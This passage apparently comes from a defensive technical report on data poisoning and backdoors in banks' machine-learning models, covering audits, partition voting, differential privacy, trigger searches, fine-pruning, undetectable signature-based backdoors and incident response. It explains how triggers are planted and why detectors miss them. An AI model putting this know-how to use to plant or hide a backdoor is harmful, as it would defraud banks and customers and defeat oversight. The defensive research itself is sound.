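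Reviewing 29,960 rows at two minutes each would take one person about 1,000 hours. Random review is therefore impractical at the 0.01% poison rate that planted a backdoor in the forest data, though it is practical at the 10% rate used in the churn experiments.

Sampling each batch separately can improve the chance of finding poisoned rows. Suppose an attacker has put 100 bad rows into a dataset of a million, a rate of 0.01%, and all of them arrived in one supplier's batch of 2,000. Within that batch the rate is 5%, so a sample of 59 rows has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing 59 rows from each of 50 batches would take 2,950 rows, about a tenth of what a simple random sample would need for the same chance. This advantage disappears if the attacker has spread the rows evenly over all the batches.

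Reviewers should also see the customer's later payments, where the row came from, and which other rows share its rare values. Without the later payments, they can't tell a false "left" label from a true one. The row's source and the related rows help with clean-label poisoning, because even the full payment history may show only a normal customer who once paid an unusual merchant.

The bank can measure how often reviewers catch altered rows by secretly adding some to the review copy. If reviewers find 10 of the 50 added rows, the one-in-five column applies. The estimate holds only for the kinds of alteration the bank added. Most false alarms will come from honest customers who behave unusually, and a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict can help identify them.

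### What an auditor may certify

An auditor can certify which checks were run, on which files, and with what results, but cannot certify from this evidence that a dataset contains no poisoned rows. If reviewers find no poisoned rows in a random sample of 299, and would have recognized any that were there, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the dataset's rows are poisoned. In a dataset of a million rows, that still allows almost 10,000 poisoned ones.

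| The auditor may certify | The auditor may not certify |
|---|---|
| The training program used files with the recorded hashes | Nobody had tampered with the files before the hashing |
| A stated share of labels matches the bank's ledger | Labels without a ledger record are true, or customers with true labels behaved honestly |
| No value broke the written range and format rules | No trigger uses ordinary values |
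| No exact duplicates with conflicting labels remain | No slightly altered copies remain |
| The listed codes, phrases and pairs showed no unexplained tie to a label at the stated cut-off | Longer combinations, rare values and triggers for the common label are absent |
| Spectral signatures, outlier tests and label-error checks flagged the listed rows, and reviewers resolved them | The rows that these tests did not flag are clean |
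| Reviewers examined a stated number of random rows and recognized a stated share of the planted ones | The poison rate is zero |
| The audit covered the listed data files and preparation programs | The finished model has no backdoor, since someone could alter its embeddings without touching the data |

The record should also list the rows the bank excluded and why, the sources nobody could trace, and the alarms that reviewers dismissed. A code that seemed to indicate emigration this year may look suspicious if the same supplier sends another 40 such customers next year. The certificate applies only to the files with those hashes, so a bank that retrains every month needs to audit the new rows each time and rerun the duplicate and label-association tests on the old and new rows together.

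## Training and testing when bad rows may remain

An audit can miss poisoned rows, so a bank also needs a training method that limits how much a few such rows can change the model. The bank must also test the finished model, because an outside trainer can plant a backdoor without leaving a trace in the bank's data.

### Splitting the customers and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a method that provably limits the effect of poisoned rows. The bank divides its customers into, say, 50 non-overlapping groups, trains a separate model on each group, and takes a vote of the 50 models for every new customer. A poisoned row belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. A random forest also takes a vote, but its trees are trained on overlapping samples, so one bad row can affect most of them.

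Suppose 38 models predict that a customer will leave and 12 predict that the customer will stay, a gap of 26 votes. Each changed group can move one vote from "leave" to "stay", which narrows the gap by two. Thirteen changed groups can produce a 25–25 tie, and 14 can reverse the decision.

Whether the decision survives the thirteenth change depends on the tie rule. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the lower number, so "leave" survives 13 changed groups if it has the lower number and 12 if "stay" does. In general, a decision survives ⌊(*a* − *b* − *t*)/2⌋ changed groups, where the brackets mean rounding down, *a* and *b* are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

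The bank never sees the votes that clean data would have produced, but it can apply the same argument in reverse, starting from the votes it did see. If bad rows reached at most 12 groups, removing them could change at most 12 of those votes, and the answer would still be "leave". The bad rows therefore didn't change the answer, though it might still be wrong for this customer.

Adding a row changes one group, but modifying a row can change two, because Levine and Feizi assign each row to a group by a hash of its contents. An altered row has a new hash, so it may leave one group and join another. A decision that survives 12 changed groups therefore survives 12 added rows but only six modified ones. A bank can avoid this by hashing a customer number that nobody can edit. The row then stays in its group when its label or values change, so 12 modified rows change at most 12 groups.

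The group a row is assigned to must not depend on the other rows or their order, or one extra row could move many others into new groups. Training must also be repeatable, so the bank has to fix the row order and the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers customers whose records contain a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. A vote of 27 to 23 withstands changes to only one or two groups, so a bank could send votes that close to a reviewer.

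No vote is guaranteed to survive changes to more than half of the groups. The 37 altered rows that planted a backdoor in the forest data would land in about 26 of 50 groups if assigned at random, twice as many as a 38–12 vote is sure to survive. Most of those groups would hold only one or two bad rows, perhaps too few to plant a backdoor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. For a guarantee against 389 bad records among 3,890 churn customers, a bank would need at least 778 models, each trained on five customers, and all of them would have to agree.

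A dishonest supplier's batch of 2,000 rows would probably reach every group. The bank could instead put each supplier's records in a separate group, so that each supplier controls only one vote. The models trained on these groups would probably be less accurate, since each would learn from only one supplier's customers.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so accuracy tends to fall as the number of groups rises. On a set of 50,000 training photographs, Levine and Feizi measured 70% accuracy with 50 groups and 45% with 1,000. With 50 groups, half of the test images were guaranteed to keep a correct answer if any nine training images were added or removed. With 250 groups, that guarantee covered only five training images, because weaker models agree less often.

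The results were much better when only the labels might be poisoned. In that version, all the models first learn from the whole set without labels, and each then uses the labels of its own group. With 1,000 groups, accuracy was 89%, and half of the photographs would still be classified correctly if any 392 labels were flipped. A bank that has pretrained an encoder on its own payment histories could do something similar by training 50 small output layers on top of it, but a backdoor in the encoder could affect all 50 votes.

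*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) divided four non-financial tabular datasets among up to 21 random forests and flipped training labels at random. The table shows accuracy on three of the datasets, first for a single forest and then for a vote of 21.

| Dataset and training rows | No flipped labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
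|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules, 1,628 | 91.9% / 88.2% | 88.4% / 89.0% | 75.8% / 84.5% |
| Android malware, 11,607 | 98.8% / 97.1% | 96.5% / 97.2% | 82.8% / 96.5% |
| Spam, 2,901 | 94.9% / 90.1% | 91.7% / 90.5% | 84.1% / 90.1% |

The vote lowered performance by two to five percentage points on clean data. With 10% of labels flipped, it raised performance by less than a point on two datasets and lowered it by more than a point on the third. It clearly helped at 30%, but that many flips would reach every group, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that level. The vote probably helped because random errors in different forests partly cancel out, so the gain is weak evidence that it would help against an attacker who chooses the rows.

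Anisetti and colleagues also redistribute the rows after hashing to make the training sets equal in size. One added row could then shift others into different sets, so a bank that wants the guarantee against added rows should skip this step.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean rows to predict accurately, a training set of *N* rows can tolerate a number of poisoned rows roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. For a bank with a million customers and a model that needs 20,000 of them, *N*/*n* is 50. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so a better method may not tolerate many more poisoned rows. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting by using each row in several models, which strengthens the guarantee.

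Partition voting could also suit tabular foundation models. A bank could split 2,400 context rows into 11 contexts of about 218 rows each and take a vote, so one mislabelled copy of a customer would affect one of the 11 votes. No one seems to have tested whether the predictions would stay accurate enough.

### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy limits the influence of each row by adding randomness to training. It was designed to hide whether a particular person's record was in the data, but it also limits the effect of a poisoned row. For a privacy parameter *ε*, adding or removing one row can multiply the probability of any training result by at most e<sup>*ε*</sup>. A smaller *ε* means more randomness and less influence for each row.

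*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) applies differential privacy to single decision trees. If a trigger has a success rate of *s* on a tree trained without poison, the expected rate after an attacker adds *x* rows is at most 1 − e<sup>−*xε*</sup>(1 − *s*), where *ε* is the privacy parameter. With *s* at 5% and *ε* at 0.01, this limit is 14% for ten added rows and 65% for a hundred. With *ε* at 0.1, it reaches 65% with ten rows.

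The next table shows how much such small values of *ε* reduce accuracy on financial data. The last column is the average accuracy that the theory guarantees when 0.1% of the training rows (8 to 13 rows) are bad.

| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Private tree, *ε* = 0.1 | Private tree, *ε* = 0.01 | Guarantee at *ε* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 77.1% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Credit | 74.8% | 52.9% | 50.8% | 44.6% |
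| Credit card default | 70.4% | 57.9% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

(For the bank marketing tree with *ε* = 0.1, another table in the paper gives 55.5%.)

These datasets have two equally common classes, so guessing would be right half the time. At *ε* = 0.01 the trees are barely better than guessing, and their guaranteed accuracy is worse than guessing. Accuracy is much better with a larger training set. On the forest data, with about 450,000 training rows, the private tree reached 72.7% at *ε* = 0.01, compared with 74.0% for an ordinary tree. By the same formula, eight bad rows could not lower that 72.7% below 67%.

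Private trees can also do better than the bound. Vos and colleagues planted a trigger in images of handwritten zeros to make trees classify them as ones. On an ordinary tree, the attack succeeded almost every time when 0.01% of the 11,200 training images were bad, or about one image. On private trees, the average success rate stayed below 20% even with 1% bad images. Clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 95.1% at *ε* = 0.1 and to 77.7% at *ε* = 0.01.

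With partition voting, a bank can show that a particular loan decision didn't depend on a dozen bad rows, while differential privacy limits the average damage over all decisions. A bank that needs differential privacy anyway also gets some protection against poisoning, but a bank with a small table has little reason to use it for that protection alone.

### Comparing the finished model with clean ones

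A bank needs to measure how much clean models differ from each other before it compares a suspect model with a reference model. Ermilova and colleagues didn't report this baseline.

Suppose the bank trains 19 reference models on the same trusted data, changing only the random seed. For each of the 20 models, including the suspect, it computes the share of customers for whom that model's prediction matches another model's, averaged over the other 19. If the suspect came from the same process, it would have a one in 20 chance of having the lowest average. If the reference models' averages range from 86% to 89% and the suspect's is 81%, something other than the seed made the suspect different.

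The cause might be poisoning, or the supplier may simply have used more recent data. The bank can check by training more reference models on data from different months. Some boosted-tree programs give the same result for any seed unless the user turns on random sampling. With those programs, the bank should vary the training rows instead of the seed. The same comparison works with rank correlation.

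A suspect model whose predictions agree with those of its reference models may still have a backdoor. If one held-out customer in 10,000 carries the trigger, the backdoor can lower agreement by at most 0.01 percentage points, far less than the difference between two random seeds.

### Searching for a trigger

The bank can instead alter the held-out customers' histories and check how the scores change. With churn models that read merchant codes, it could append each of the 344 codes to the histories of 1,000 customers and look for codes that move the suspect model's scores but not the reference models'. That takes 344,000 predictions per model. Testing all ordered pairs of codes would take about 118 million, which is still practical. But there are 4.8 trillion sequences of five codes, too many to try even on a single customer.

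Triggers are hard to find in tables because a single important column can change even a clean model's prediction. Pleiter and colleagues searched for triggers by trying every plausible value of each column, including some slightly outside the normal range. In the forest data, high elevations sent nearly everything to one class even in a clean model. In the backdoored model, the search showed a false trigger as well as the real one, because elevations near 500 always produced a class that the attacker hadn't chosen. In a clean loan model, one value of the credit grade sent over 90% of predictions to a single class. The search was more useful when the trigger was in a column of little importance, but it could miss triggers that combined two columns.

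Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method designed for images, automates the search for backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that sends all inputs to that class. A backdoor lets a small change send inputs to the attacker's class, so the change found for that class should be unusually small. The method scores each class by how far the size of its change is from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of those distances, and flags scores above 2 as suspicious.

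With two classes, this score can't distinguish one from the other, because two numbers are always equally far from their median. Suppose "stay" needs a change of size 2 and "leave" needs one of size 40. The median is 21, and both sizes are 19 away from it, so the median distance is also 19. Both classes therefore score 19/(1.4826 × 19), or 0.67. Any other two different sizes would give the same score.

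This probably explains why Neural Cleanse never detected CatBack in tests by Tajalli and colleagues, a result that looks worse for defenders than it is. Four of their five datasets have two classes, and 23 of the 24 scores for those datasets lie between 0.66 and 0.69, whether the model was clean or backdoored. Only the forest data, which has seven classes, properly tested the method. The method failed on that dataset, where the highest score, 1.91, belonged to a clean model.

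Tajalli and colleagues also tried Beatrix, a detector that compares correlations between values inside the network with those for clean inputs. It also scores each class by its distance from a median and reports the logarithm of the score. CatBack's models got −0.39, the logarithm of 0.67, in 12 of 15 cases. Beatrix may therefore have had the same problem with two classes, although they take the low scores as a sign that the attack hides well.

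Pleiter and colleagues mention a later search method for two-class models but didn't test it on their tables. A bank could also compare the suspect model's smallest changes directly with those of its reference models. If "stay" needs a change of about 15 in every reference model but 2 in the suspect model, the bank would have reason to investigate.

### Pruning and retraining a suspect network

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor without requiring the defender to find its trigger. A backdoor may rely on neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate, so the defender runs clean inputs through the network, removes the neurons that respond least, and trains what remains on clean data.

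Pleiter and colleagues tried this on FT-Transformer after planting a single-column trigger in the forest data.

| Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| After pruning half of the selected neurons | 70.2% | 1.7% |
| After further training on 20,000 clean rows | 92.1% | 4.2% |

A bank would struggle to repeat this success. Clean accuracy began to fall early in the pruning, but the attack success rate didn't change until about 20% of the neurons had been removed. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could stop pruning once it no longer worked. A bank that doesn't know the trigger sees only the falling accuracy, and may stop too soon or prune so much that it ruins the model.

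The method did much worse against CatBack. Tajalli and colleagues removed up to 90% of the neurons in the same kind of layer and then trained the network further. The table shows how often the network still put triggered rows in the attacker's chosen class, next to the share of ordinary rows that belong to that class anyway.

| Dataset | Rows already in the target class | SAINT | FT-Transformer |
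|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 24% | 84.3% | 25.4% |
| Bank marketing | 47% | 99.96% | 23.3% |
| Forest types | 49% | 65.5% | 98.7% |
| Card fraud | 0.2% | 91.5% | 0.15% |
| Particle physics | 53% | 77.7% | 64.0% |

On a sixth dataset, of poker hands, the rates were 66% for SAINT and 75% for FT-Transformer. Tajalli and colleagues say that fine-pruning failed in more than 75% of cases, but attack success rates stayed above 60% in nine of the 12 cases, which is exactly 75%. That count also somewhat understates how well the defence worked, because a clean model would give the target answer for about half of the forest and particle physics rows. The 64% and 65.5% rates may therefore reflect a badly weakened backdoor, though the 99.96% on bank marketing data clearly does not.

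Both studies tested FT-Transformer on the forest data, and the attack success rate ended at 4.2% in one and 98.7% in the other. CatBack spreads its trigger over many columns, which may involve more of the neurons that the model needs for ordinary predictions. Boosted trees have no neurons to prune, so a bank that suspects a backdoor in a boosted-tree model has to retrain it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

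In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) prove that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. If a bank's search finds nothing, a better search may not help. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a loan model. The provider delivers a model that passes every accuracy test, and can then get any applicant approved by slightly changing the application.

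One of their constructions works with any model and uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer confirm who sent a message. The provider adds a component that checks whether part of the application contains a valid signature of the rest. If it does, the component returns the provider's chosen answer; otherwise, it returns the original model's answer. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature. So a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers can't find one where the altered and original models differ, unless it can break the signature scheme. Even an applicant who has received one working trigger can't make another.

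A bank that can inspect the model might notice the signature check. The paper's other main construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through a layer of random numbers and trains only the part after it. The provider follows the training procedure exactly, except that it draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. The paper gives a similar result for a simple type of neural network with random weights, under a different hardness assumption.

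The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who can only poison rows can't add a signature check or choose the random numbers, and the proof for a fully visible model doesn't extend to boosted trees or ordinary Transformers. The signature must also fit in the input. A common 512-bit signature would take about 61 payments if each payment carried one of 344 merchant codes, though a long free-text field could easily hold it. A provider who returns only predictions could more easily use a secret sequence of five merchant codes, because there are too many such sequences to search exhaustively.

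*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the earlier result on undetectable backdoors to general neural networks whose supplier has scrambled them with a cryptographic technique that hides how they work. A bank can respond by refusing to buy a scrambled model.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the true answers follow a nearly linear rule, for instance, the user can query the model at random points and combine the results into an answer for the real customer, so a trigger in the customer's data never reaches the model intact. The method requires the true pattern to have a simple form like this, which a bank can't assume for churn or fraud.

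The 2022 paper also discusses more general remedies. A provider could prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers that it didn't choose alone. The bank could also add random noise to each input and average the predictions, which defeats triggers that depend on changes smaller than the noise. This suits amounts better than merchant codes, and the noise may reduce accuracy. Further training isn't dependable, since the paper shows how to build a backdoor that survives it.

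### What to do with each kind of access

The right course depends on what the bank can inspect and rerun.

| What the bank has | What it can do | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, code and model | Audit the data, retrain with its own random seeds, use partition voting | Triggers made of ordinary values in correctly labelled rows |
| Model only | Inspect its structure, compare it with reference models, search for triggers, try fine-pruning | Long triggers, and patterns in the supplier's random numbers |
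| Predictions only | Compare with reference models and search for short triggers | Almost any longer trigger, and changes the supplier makes later |

With the data and the code, the bank can rerun the supplier's training using the supplier's seeds. An identical parameter file would confirm that the delivered model came from that data and code, although some hardware produces small differences between runs. The bank should then test the data for poisoned rows, using methods such as spectral signatures. After that, it should train again with its own seeds and use that copy, because a match doesn't rule out seeds the supplier picked on purpose.

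A bank that receives only the model should limit the input details that could carry a trigger. It can merge rare codes, round amounts and remove text fields that add little accuracy, then check that the model still works well enough. Passing the comparison and the trigger search may be enough for a model that recommends products, but it isn't enough for one that approves loans, where a single mistake chosen by the attacker could cover the cost of the attack.

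If the supplier returns only predictions, the bank should run its own reference model and have staff review high-value decisions on which the two models disagree widely. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and the bank should repeat the acceptance tests for each change. These tests can't prove that the supplier's model is free of backdoors, so the bank should not release money based on its predictions alone.

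Retraining from trusted data is the only sound course once a bank has confirmed a trigger or found tampering that it can't fully trace. The same applies if an untrusted party trained a model for decisions that outsiders could profit from. The bank has to start from random parameters, since the supplier's parameters or encoder could restore the backdoor. If it has too little trusted data for a complex model, it should train a simpler one on what it has and leave more cases to its staff.

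## Protecting deployed decisions and recovering from an attack

Retraining from trusted data gives a bank a sound model, but it doesn't reverse loans that the poisoned model has already approved. The damage depends on what the bank does with each score. Zeng and colleagues point out that in many financial systems, a score leads directly to a blocked payment or an approved loan, with little chance for anyone to intervene. These systems also reuse their own outputs as later inputs, so an error can affect later decisions too.

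### Who pays for a wrong decision

Churn, fraud and credit models each lead to a decision about one customer or payment. In money-laundering checks, a model scores payments and customers, investigators review those with high scores, and the bank reports to the authorities any cases that still look suspicious.

| Wrong decision | Who bears the harm | When it shows | Can the bank reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
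| Retention offer to a customer who would have stayed | The bank | Perhaps never | Rarely, though the offer expires |
| No offer to a customer about to leave | The bank | Within months | Sometimes, with a later offer |
| Fraudulent payment accepted | The account holder or the bank, depending on refund rules | Hours to months | It can refund the victim but often can't recover the money |
| Honest payment blocked | The customer and the merchant | Almost at once | It can release the payment but can't undo a missed deadline |
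| Bad loan approved | The bank, and the borrower if honest | After months | Hardly, once it has paid out the money |
| Good applicant refused | The applicant | Perhaps never | It can decide again, but the purchase may have fallen through |
| Laundering missed | Victims of the original crime, and later the bank through penalties | After years, if ever | No, it can only report late |
| Honest customer flagged for laundering | The customer | When the bank freezes or closes the account | It can reopen the account |

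Some of these errors stay hidden because nobody has a reason to report them. A customer who takes a retention offer and stays looks like a success, even if they had never thought of leaving. A refused applicant has no repayment record that could prove the bank wrong, and a launderer won't report a payment that should have been stopped.

The bank has to look for such errors. It can withhold the offer from a few randomly chosen customers whom the model selected, and see how many stay anyway. Staff can reconsider a random sample of refused loans, and investigators can look at some payments with low laundering scores.

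An attacker may also aim to cause false alarms. Lunghi and colleagues describe attacks that use them to disable a service.

### Five hundred accounts in a million

Suppose a bank has a million customers and an attacker controls 500 accounts that carry a trigger. The backdoor can lower accuracy by at most 500/1,000,000, or 0.05 percentage points, which happens if a clean model would have been right about all 500 accounts and the backdoored model is wrong about all of them. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because a clean model would probably misjudge some of these accounts too.

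A drop in accuracy from 80.00% to 79.95% would go unnoticed, because accuracy measured on a random sample of 100,000 customers typically varies by about 0.13 points from one sample to the next (√(0.8 × 0.2/100,000)).

The cost depends on the decision. If the model hands out retention offers worth £50, the bank wastes 500 × £50, or £25,000. Suppose instead that it approves loans of £10,000, and that interest covers a normal default rate of 5%. If 35% of these borrowers default and the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, the added loss is 500 × £10,000 × 0.30 × 0.60, or £900,000. That is 36 times as much for the same fall in accuracy. If the borrowers are a gang that never meant to repay, the bank could lose up to the full £5 million.

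These sums help in deciding how much auditing each model deserves. The hand review of 2,950 rows, sampled batch by batch, would take about 98 hours and cost roughly £3,900 at £40 an hour. If the review would stop half of all attacks, it pays for itself when the probability of an attack exceeds £3,900 divided by half the loss a successful attack would cause.

| Model | Loss from the attack | Chance of an attack at which the review pays for itself |
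|---|---|---|
| Churn | £25,000 | 31% |
| Credit | £900,000 | 0.87% |

There are no public cases, so nobody knows the true chance of an attack. But a bank can reasonably doubt that its retention offers face a one-in-three chance, especially since an attacker would earn very little for running 500 accounts. A one-in-115 chance of an attack on its loans would be much harder to rule out.

On these numbers, the churn model warrants the cheap automatic checks, such as file hashes, recomputed labels and range rules. The credit model also warrants the hand review, the statistical tests and a full acceptance test of the finished model. A bank that pays £500 to keep a mortgage customer should redo the calculation, because its churn loss would be £250,000.

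The calculation counts only harm to the bank. The bank may lose nothing for years after missing a launderer, and may never lose anything by wrongly refusing an applicant. For money-laundering and credit models, the bank should therefore base the level of auditing on the worst harm anyone could suffer, even when its own expected loss is small.

### Controls on release and live use

No published experiment seems to have tested a full set of release and monitoring controls against a poisoned transaction model. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified benchmarks, not under real financial operating conditions. Most of what follows is therefore recommended practice, supported by arithmetic or by what a financial supervisor expects.

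**An employee who can record outcomes should not also be able to release a model trained on them.** The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, expects the staff who validate a model to be independent of those who build and own it (*Model risk management principles for banks*, 2023). That rule doesn't cover the back-office team that closes fraud cases, so the bank has to extend it to them. Nobody has measured how many attacks this separation prevents, and it can't stop two employees who collude.

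A named person should approve each retraining, and should be free to refuse, after reviewing the hashes of the data files, any new sources, the change in the share of each label, and the test results. Many banks retrain on a schedule, which can turn approval into a formality.

The approver should compare the new model with one from a year ago as well as last week's. In the earlier example of one account over three retrainings, the transfer limit rose by 21%, 10% and 5%. A rule that blocked any single rise above 25% would have allowed all three, although the limit rose by 40% in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority likewise expects banks to test self-updating models for material changes that build up over time, by comparing outputs from before and after with actual outcomes.

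**The new model first runs beside the old one.** For a few weeks, both score the same live customers, but only the old model's scores lead to decisions. Staff then look at the customers for whom the two models give conflicting scores.

This greatly reduces the number of accounts that need to be reviewed by hand. Suppose the models disagree on 2% of the million customers, or 20,000, and that these include the 500 triggered accounts. A random sample of 119 disagreements has a 95% chance of including at least one triggered account. Sampling from all customers would require 5,990 accounts for the same chance.

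Some experimental evidence supports this control but also shows its limits. The comparisons by Ermilova and colleagues exposed some poisoned churn models but not those with altered embeddings, because no test customer had used the rare codes. An attacker who withholds the trigger until the new model goes live would escape detection in the same way. The comparison also fails if the old model has the same backdoor.

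**Capping automatic decisions** limits the loss even if nobody detects the attack. Suppose the bank pays out at most 50 automatically approved loans a month to customers who joined in the past year, and sends the rest to staff. If missed repayments expose the attack after three months, the bank loses 150 × £1,800, or £270,000, instead of £900,000. This assumes that all 500 accounts are new and that staff refuse the loans they review. Patient attackers could use older accounts, and honest new customers will sometimes wait longer.

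Supervisors mostly discuss limits on a model's use for models with a known problem. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests limiting a model's use, or monitoring it more closely, when an urgent need requires using it before validation is complete. Because a model with a backdoor can pass validation, it makes sense to keep a permanent cap on high-value decisions.

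**Banks can monitor approval rates for small groups as well as overall averages.** Loan defaults take months to appear, but a bank knows its approval rates the same day. Suppose each of 200 brokers sends 1,000 applications and the model usually approves 600, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5. If 40 wrong approvals raise one broker's total to 640, that total is 2.6 standard deviations above normal. About one of the 200 brokers would reach that level by chance, so an analyst could check every alarm.

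If the attacker instead spreads 500 accounts evenly over the brokers, each broker has only two or three of them and none stands out. The bank should also group customers by supplier, account age, rare merchant code and the employee who recorded the data. Checking more groups produces more false alarms, and the support for this control is only statistical.

To be able to roll back to an earlier model, the bank should store each release's parameters, training data, labels, preparation programs and random seeds where the model team can't edit them. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to include retired models in their model lists, and notes that a retired model can serve as a benchmark for its successor.

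A backup is useful only if it predates the tampering. Keeping the last three monthly models isn't enough, because customers may report fraud months late and a bad loan may take a year to default, so a bank may not discover the tampering until long after it happened. Privacy law limits how long the bank can keep customers' records, so the bank should decide the retention period in advance. It should also rehearse restoring an old model, which may need a data column that the live system no longer supplies.

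### When somebody suspects an attack

Suppose the bank retrains its credit model on the first of each month. On 1 June, an analyst notices that 30 defaulted loans went to customers who had each paid once under the same rare merchant code. According to the logs, one employee changed the labels of other customers with that code, starting on 10 January.

The bank should first stop the model from approving loans on its own, without waiting for proof of an attack. If 5,000 applications arrive each day and 20 employees can each review 60, staff can handle only 1,200. They could review the largest loans and leave the smallest to fixed rules or an older model, while the rest wait.

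Different models need different fallbacks. A bank can stop sending retention offers, but switching off its fraud checks lets fraud through, and blocking all payments holds up people's wages. Money-laundering checks are legally required, so they have to continue with an older model or written rules.

Emergency measures can also do damage. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's account of recent cyberattacks, warns that cancelling system passwords or taking systems offline may interrupt an important service for longer than the financial firm's own limit allows. The bank should therefore choose a fallback for each model before it needs one.

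Investigators should preserve the evidence before anyone retrains the model or cleans the data. They need copies of the live model, every training set since January, the data-preparation programs, the access logs and the inputs behind each decision, including any context rows. They should hash the copies and give them to someone outside the model team, because the attacker may be on that team. The suspect's write access should end at the same time.

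They should also separate established facts from guesses. A&O Shearman observes that early accounts of an incident tend to become the official record, and that AI tools used in investigations can introduce errors. Someone who knows the bank's systems should check the tools' output before it goes into a report to a regulator.

To find affected customers, the bank rescores every loan application since the first suspect release on 1 February, using the original inputs. It can do this immediately with January's model, whose training data predates the tampering, and repeat it later with a newly trained clean model.

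At 5,000 applications a day, the bank made about 600,000 decisions in those four months. If the two models disagree on 2% of them, it has 12,000 cases to examine. Most will be ordinary disagreements, since even two clean models disagree on some applications. The bank should start with applications that contain the trigger, then those where several clean models all contradict the original decision. Some customers will have used the rare code innocently, so the trigger alone does not prove fraud.

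### Why deleting the bad rows doesn't repair the model

Deleting the poisoned rows protects the next model the bank trains from scratch but doesn't change the current one. Those rows have already shaped the current model's parameters, and it doesn't use the training data again when it makes predictions. If a planted merchant code adds 3 to a customer's *z* and so raises a churn score from 0.40 to 0.93, it will still do so after the rows are deleted.

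Further training on the cleaned table may not help either. If only poisoned records contained the code, the cleaned table has no sequences with it, so the code's row in the embedding layer keeps roughly the values it learned from the poisoned records. Changes in other layers might weaken the backdoor, but only by accident.

Boosted trees have the same problem. Adding new trees to an existing model leaves the old ones in place, including the one with the split that singles out customers recorded as having an impossible 66 years at the bank.

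Some designs make the repair easier. A tabular foundation model rereads its labelled context rows for each prediction, so deleting a bad one corrects the next prediction, as long as the bank also clears any stored copies. With partition voting, the bank has to retrain only the models whose groups contained bad rows. If investigators trace all the bad rows to three of 50 groups, the bank can keep the other 47 models.

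In the June case, the bank should retrain on its last trusted data snapshot from before 10 January. The employee had already been changing labels for months by April, so that month's training set is unsafe too, even though it may look cleaner than May's. The bank can add later records from sources that investigators have cleared, after recomputing their labels from the ledger. It should start training from random parameters, then check that the known trigger no longer moves the new model's scores more than it moves a reference model's.

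The bank also has to trace everything built on the poisoned model. The model's decisions may have become training labels for another model, and someone else's dataset may include its scores. After replacing those labels and scores as well, the bank can return to automatic decisions in stages, starting with small loans and a low cap.

### Correcting past decisions

Replacing the model doesn't help customers whom the old one treated wrongly. The bank should invite wrongly refused applicants to apply again, tell them the earlier refusal was an error, and correct any record it sent to a credit bureau.

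Wrongly approved loans need more care. An honest borrower may have triggered the backdoor by accident, and demanding immediate repayment could cause the default that the bank wants to avoid. The bank can offer such borrowers lower payments or a longer term, and pursue only borrowers against whom it has separate evidence of fraud.

After an attack on a fraud model, the bank should refund victims and correct the labels and the customers' payment histories. After an attack on money-laundering checks, investigators must recheck the payments that the model passed and file late reports on any suspicious ones. They should also reopen accounts that the bank closed because of false alarms. The bank can let £50 retention offers expire, because cancelling them would probably annoy customers enough to outweigh the savings.

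UK banks may also have to report the incident. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, said its existing rules on major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A poisoned credit model that a bank caught just before release could plausibly count as a near-miss.

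### What the law and supervisors require

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has the most direct rule on poisoning. Article 15, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says a high-risk system's safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate its training data or pretrained components. A summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that these measures should suit the system's risks and context, though the summary has no legal force.

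Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. The Act's duty to guard against data poisoning therefore applies to consumer credit models but not to fraud models, even though outsiders can more easily influence a fraud model that retrains on recent payments. Fraud systems still fall under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has required banks to manage technology risks and report major incidents since January 2025.

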